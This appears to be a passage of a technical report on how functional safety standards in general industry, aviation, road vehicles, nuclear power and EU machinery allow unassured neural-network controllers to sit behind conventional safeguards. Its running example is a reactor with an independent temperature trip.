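| General industry | Yes, if it is independent of the safeguard and its demand rate is known | Hazards, demand rate, dangerous failure modes, independence, the safeguard's integrity | An assessor, who must be more independent the higher the integrity level |
| Aviation | Possibly, mainly on unmanned aircraft, if the authority agrees | Hazard assessment, limits, delays, coverage, evidence for the monitor and fallback | The civil aviation authority |
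| Road vehicles | Yes, where a separate safeguard meets the requirement alone, which is rare in automated driving | Division of integrity levels, dependent-failure analysis, and a safety case for automated driving | An approval authority in countries that use UN rules; the manufacturer in the United States |
| Nuclear | Plausibly, outside the systems that protect the plant | A safety case or safety analysis for the plant | The national nuclear regulator |
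| Machinery in the EU | Yes, if conventional safety functions deal with the hazards | Risk assessment and technical file | The manufacturer, or an outside body if machine learning performs a safety function |

A standard becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. Otherwise, following it may still be the easiest way to show that a system meets a broader legal duty.

### General functional safety

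IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is needed no more than once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of failure on demand.

| Level | Fails on at most | Strictest end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 demand in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
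| SIL 4 | 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The goal was for the reactor with the trip to exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years. With one demand every ten years, the trip may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, the strictest end of SIL 3. With one demand a year, it may fail on at most one in 100,000, the strictest end of SIL 4. If a network makes demands ten times as often, the trip must therefore meet a SIL one level higher.

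The standard also sets conditions for treating a control system, such as the reactor's neural network, as ordinary equipment with no integrity level. The automation supplier Omron reproduces a summary by the IEC, which publishes the standard:

- The safety analysis must allow for more than one dangerous failure of the control system in 100,000 hours.
- The owner must demonstrate that the control system achieves the failure rate that the analysis allows for.
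- The owner must determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system must be separate from, and independent of, all safety-related systems.

Since 100,000 hours is about 11 years, the owner is only just allowed to assume one demand every ten years. But if technicians test the trip only once a year, meeting the goal requires no more than one demand a century, and the owner is not allowed to claim that for an ordinary control system, however good its record. The monitor and the old controller would probably count as part of the control system too, unless engineers developed them as safety-related equipment.

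The second condition is hard to meet in a safety case that makes no claim about the AI, because it requires evidence of how often the network will create a need for the trip. Developers can instead assume a demand rate too high for anyone to dispute, and specify the trip for that rate. For functions that act more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour instead of per demand. The reactor's goal then becomes roughly one dangerous failure in a billion hours, again the strictest end of SIL 4, which few process plants would attempt. An assured limiter between the network and the heater is a cheaper solution, because the demand rate then depends on failures of the limiter.

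The condition about failure modes is easier to meet, because the hazard analysis already assumes that the heater may do anything at any time.

### AI inside and outside the safety function

IEC 61508 was not written with machine learning in mind. ISO and the IEC addressed the gap in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. The technical report notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI outright. It also states that an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone. It gives four usage levels as an example of how to classify AI.

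| Usage level | Role of the AI | May it learn during operation? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | No |
| B | A tool for developing the safety-related system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Yes |

A second scale rates how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing safety standards suffice for class I, while class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III.

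The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The reactor's network can do this, so it seems to belong at level C, even though it has no part in the trip, which would suggest level D. The level matters because a class III network has no known route to acceptance at level C, whereas existing methods of risk reduction apply to every class at level D.

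The owner could argue for level D by preventing the network from affecting the demand rate that the safety analysis relies on. Either the assured limiter or a trip specified for the highest demand rate the network could cause would do this. Separating the programs on a shared computer, which the report mentions as an example of level D, would not be enough, because the network could still overheat the vessel every day.

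The scheme allows online learning only at level D. Winther and Fredriksen say a black-box AI could keep learning in operation, but under this scheme that depends on showing that the AI's effect on the demand rate does not matter.

Putting AI inside the safety function requires far more documentation than using a conventional safeguard. The developer has to choose desirable properties for three stages (acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs), then select methods and acceptance criteria for each. The developer also has to give an overall argument, for example in an assurance case, that these criteria fit the accepted level of risk. With a conventional safeguard, most of the work is instead done on equipment that existing standards cover.

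The report is only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

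IEC 61508 is also changing. The 2010 edition remains in force, but the 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's listing (2026). A draft of its first part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft leaves out class III software, which would therefore have no integrity level, though engineers may still assign one to the hardware that runs it.

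### How a safeguard lowers the integrity level of the AI

Car makers have an explicit rule for dividing a safety requirement between two parts. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest (ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level). Below ASIL A is QM, for quality management, which means that normal development practice is enough. Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts in three ways:

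- ASIL C for one part and ASIL A for the other
- ASIL B for both
- ASIL D for one part and QM for the other.

Only the last split lets engineers use the AI without safety evidence for it. The safeguard must still meet the full ASIL D.

The split is allowed only if each part can meet the original requirement by itself and a dependent-failure analysis shows that no single cause can defeat both parts. Engineers must still integrate and test the combined parts to the level of the original requirement.

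The first condition is the hardest to meet in automated driving. Suppose the requirement that a car must not hit obstacles is rated ASIL D, and engineers assign QM to the car's learned perception and ASIL D to a lidar detector like the one in Perception Simplex. The detector can meet the requirement alone for a parked lorry in clear weather, but it gives no guarantee for a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. Meeting the requirement for pedestrians therefore still depends partly on the AI, so the split is invalid. Using the AI's lane positions to reduce unnecessary braking, as Synergistic Simplex does, also weakens the case for independence.

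Other sectors apply the same idea with different limits.

| Framework | Requirement | Level of the safeguard | Lowest level of the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | ASIL D | QM |
| IEC 61508 | Any SIL | The full SIL | None, for an ordinary control system that meets the four conditions |
| ARP4754A (aircraft systems) | Prevent a catastrophic failure | A, the highest | C |

IEC 61508 also lets two independent parts with the same level of rigour count together as one level higher. This does not help when one of the parts is an unassured network, because the network has no level.

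The aviation rule is the most restrictive. If two parts together prevent a catastrophe and one of them meets level A, the other must still meet level C. Level C requires substantial evidence about how the developers built the part, which an unassured neural network does not have.

### Aviation

The ASTM standard on run-time assurance goes further than the ordinary aviation rule by allowing a part with no assurance level. Designers set the assurance level of the other parts according to the harm that a failure of the AI could cause. They derive requirements for these parts, add the requirements to the specification of the aircraft system and verify them with accepted engineering methods. ASTM also intends the design to let designers upgrade the unassured function after certification with few changes to the approval.

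ASTM lists the 2021 version as active, but an authority may still not accept it for a particular aircraft. ASTM wrote that the standard is "anticipated" to provide a means of acceptance, and that no accepted formal guidance then existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. ASTM says only that the standard may suit some aspects of aircraft with people on board. For a hazard that could kill passengers, an applicant would have to agree on the approach with the authority early.

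The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on what it calls learning assurance, which covers a learned component's data, training and verification. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in operation, and proposes starting with low-risk uses.

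Grosvenor and colleagues argue that these documents, together with research on run-time assurance, converge on placing a learned component behind an independent monitor. They acknowledge that the documents differ in status and do not form a single certification regime. But their claim still understates the differences between the positions. Learning assurance requires evidence about the learned component itself, while the ASTM approach is attractive because it does not.

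SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, are jointly preparing a process standard for airborne AI, ARP6983/ED-324, which Grosvenor and colleagues describe as still in development. Until authorities accept a general method, a designer who wants to leave the AI unassured has to negotiate with them case by case.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a chip that fails or software that departs from its specification. A neural network that misses a pedestrian may be working as built. Dividing the integrity levels correctly under ISO 26262 could therefore still leave a car unsafe. Adler and Klaes explain that ISO 21448 grew out of this gap and covers hazards from performance limits and poor awareness of the situation. An early version of ISO 21448 mentioned that high levels of automation might need further measures.

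ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI. A late draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), includes examples of architectural measures and chapters on data and on the documents developers must produce. The vocabulary may still change, since ISO's *New work items* (2026) includes a proposal for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case instead of a set of integrity levels. Developers may choose any technology and architecture, but they must argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe and address long lists of hazards and common mistakes. An assessor independent of the developers checks the argument. A conventional safeguard fits this approach well, because developers can base the argument on it for the situations where it works and must explain what protects people in the others.

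Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving that combines a safety case with tests, in-service monitoring and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so no federal regulator has to accept a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale.

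The safety argument for lane assist or cruise control may depend mostly on the division of integrity levels. For a driverless car, an approval authority has to judge the whole vehicle in traffic, including situations where the safeguard needs learned perception.

### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant relies on its shutdown system to meet its safety goals, so its control system could include unassured AI if the AI cannot impair the shutdown system or make shutdown necessary more often than the safety case allows. No AI-specific rule permits this, so the operator has to justify it for each plant. In Britain, the operator writes the safety case and the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses it.

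The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets no binding requirements. It discusses AI in terms of how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has, an approach that suits systems whose safety case does not rely on assurance of the AI. A conventional shutdown system can make the AI's failure less serious, and the regulator can ask for evidence that it does.

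Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The assessment lists several difficulties with AI, including conditions that differ from the training data and the lack of a reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors, known as Part 57, the Commission anticipates autonomous operation. This could make the conventional safeguard more important, because no operator would be in the control room to notice the AI behaving oddly.

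Human supervision is a weaker substitute than it may appear. ISO/IEC TR 5469, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that a person overseeing an AI can add risk. In its example, an automated car is going slowly because of black ice, and a driver who has not noticed the ice takes over. A nuclear operator could similarly override a cautious controller for a reason that seems sensible in the control room.

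### Machinery and robots in the EU

The self-driving cart that carries drums along a corridor is machinery under EU law. A laser scanner with a fixed rule stops the cart for anything in its path, so the network that chooses its route does not need to be assured. The cart's maker has to assess the risks, show that the scanner and brakes address them, and keep a technical file that authorities can inspect.

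The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. The Directive requires that a software fault in the control system not lead to a hazardous situation. Adler and Klaes point out that the standards that help manufacturers show this are written for conventional programming, so a manufacturer could hardly demonstrate compliance with them if AI performed the safety function.

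The new Regulation provides a route for such AI, but a more demanding one. A notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess any component or embedded system that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network that no longer learns after installation. Manufacturers can avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of the safety function.

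The Regulation also requires the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, even if the safety functions are conventional. A conventional geofence could enforce the movement space for the cart. The task is harder to enforce from outside, because the cart could deliver the wrong chemical to the reactor without leaving its permitted corridor.

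The EU's AI Act adds a second test. As enacted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The network that steers the cart does not perform a safety function. Whether its failure endangers anyone depends on the scanner and brakes, so the maker needs much of the safety case to establish which rules apply. An AI safety component counts as high-risk under this part of the Act if the product also needs an outside conformity assessment.

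According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Machinery Regulation is the better starting point for a machine builder because it applies sooner and addresses the physical hazards directly.

### Prescribed measures or a reasoned argument?

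Under prescriptive approval, a standard specifies what developers must do, and an assessor checks that they have done it. IEC 61508 works largely this way for software. BSI's draft of its third part requires measures for avoiding and controlling faults, graded by how rigorous the software has to be. Under argument-based approval, the developer chooses the measures and has to convince the assessor that they are sufficient.

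Prescriptive rules have advantages. A small manufacturer can find out the cost of compliance before starting. Two competent assessors should reach similar verdicts, and a persuasive author cannot easily talk them out of a required test. The rules also preserve lessons from many earlier projects that a new team might otherwise have to learn from its own accidents.

Adler and Klaes argue that this approach does not extend easily to AI. Extending it would mean adding tables of measures for machine learning, one for each safety integrity level (SIL). These measures should be as effective as the existing ones for ordinary software at the same level, but the standards do not specify how effective those are. The numerical targets for each SIL apply to random hardware faults, while all software faults count as systematic, meaning that they come from design. Nobody can therefore work out what an equivalent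 measure for a neural network would have to achieve.

They also doubt that AI could meet the targets if someone did apply them. A SIL 4 function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Learned models for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one case in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. These error rates date from 2022 and some models have improved since, but an average error rate on test data would still not be enough evidence for SIL 4.

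Argument-based approval can accommodate new technology, but it depends heavily on the people involved. An assessor needs to understand the system well enough to notice a missing step in the argument, but the developer usually knows far more about it. Different assessors may accept different arguments for similar plants. A company could also look for a lenient assessor, which is harder when a standard specifies the required tests.

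A conventional safeguard makes the dispute less important. The reactor's engineers can develop the trip under prescriptive rules, because it contains only technology that those rules cover. They need an argument mainly for what the rules do not settle: whether the trip deals with every hazard that the network could create, how often the network will require it to act, and what the trip and the network might share. The assessor can then concentrate on those questions rather than on how to test conventional parts such as a thermometer.

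The third edition of IEC 61508 partly supports this combination. The IEC lists more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who carry out assurance activities, and Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures. These changes make it more likely that someone qualified and independent reads the safety argument, and that the parts shared by the AI and its safeguard are examined before an accident happens. They do not give an assessor a way to determine whether a particular argument is sound.
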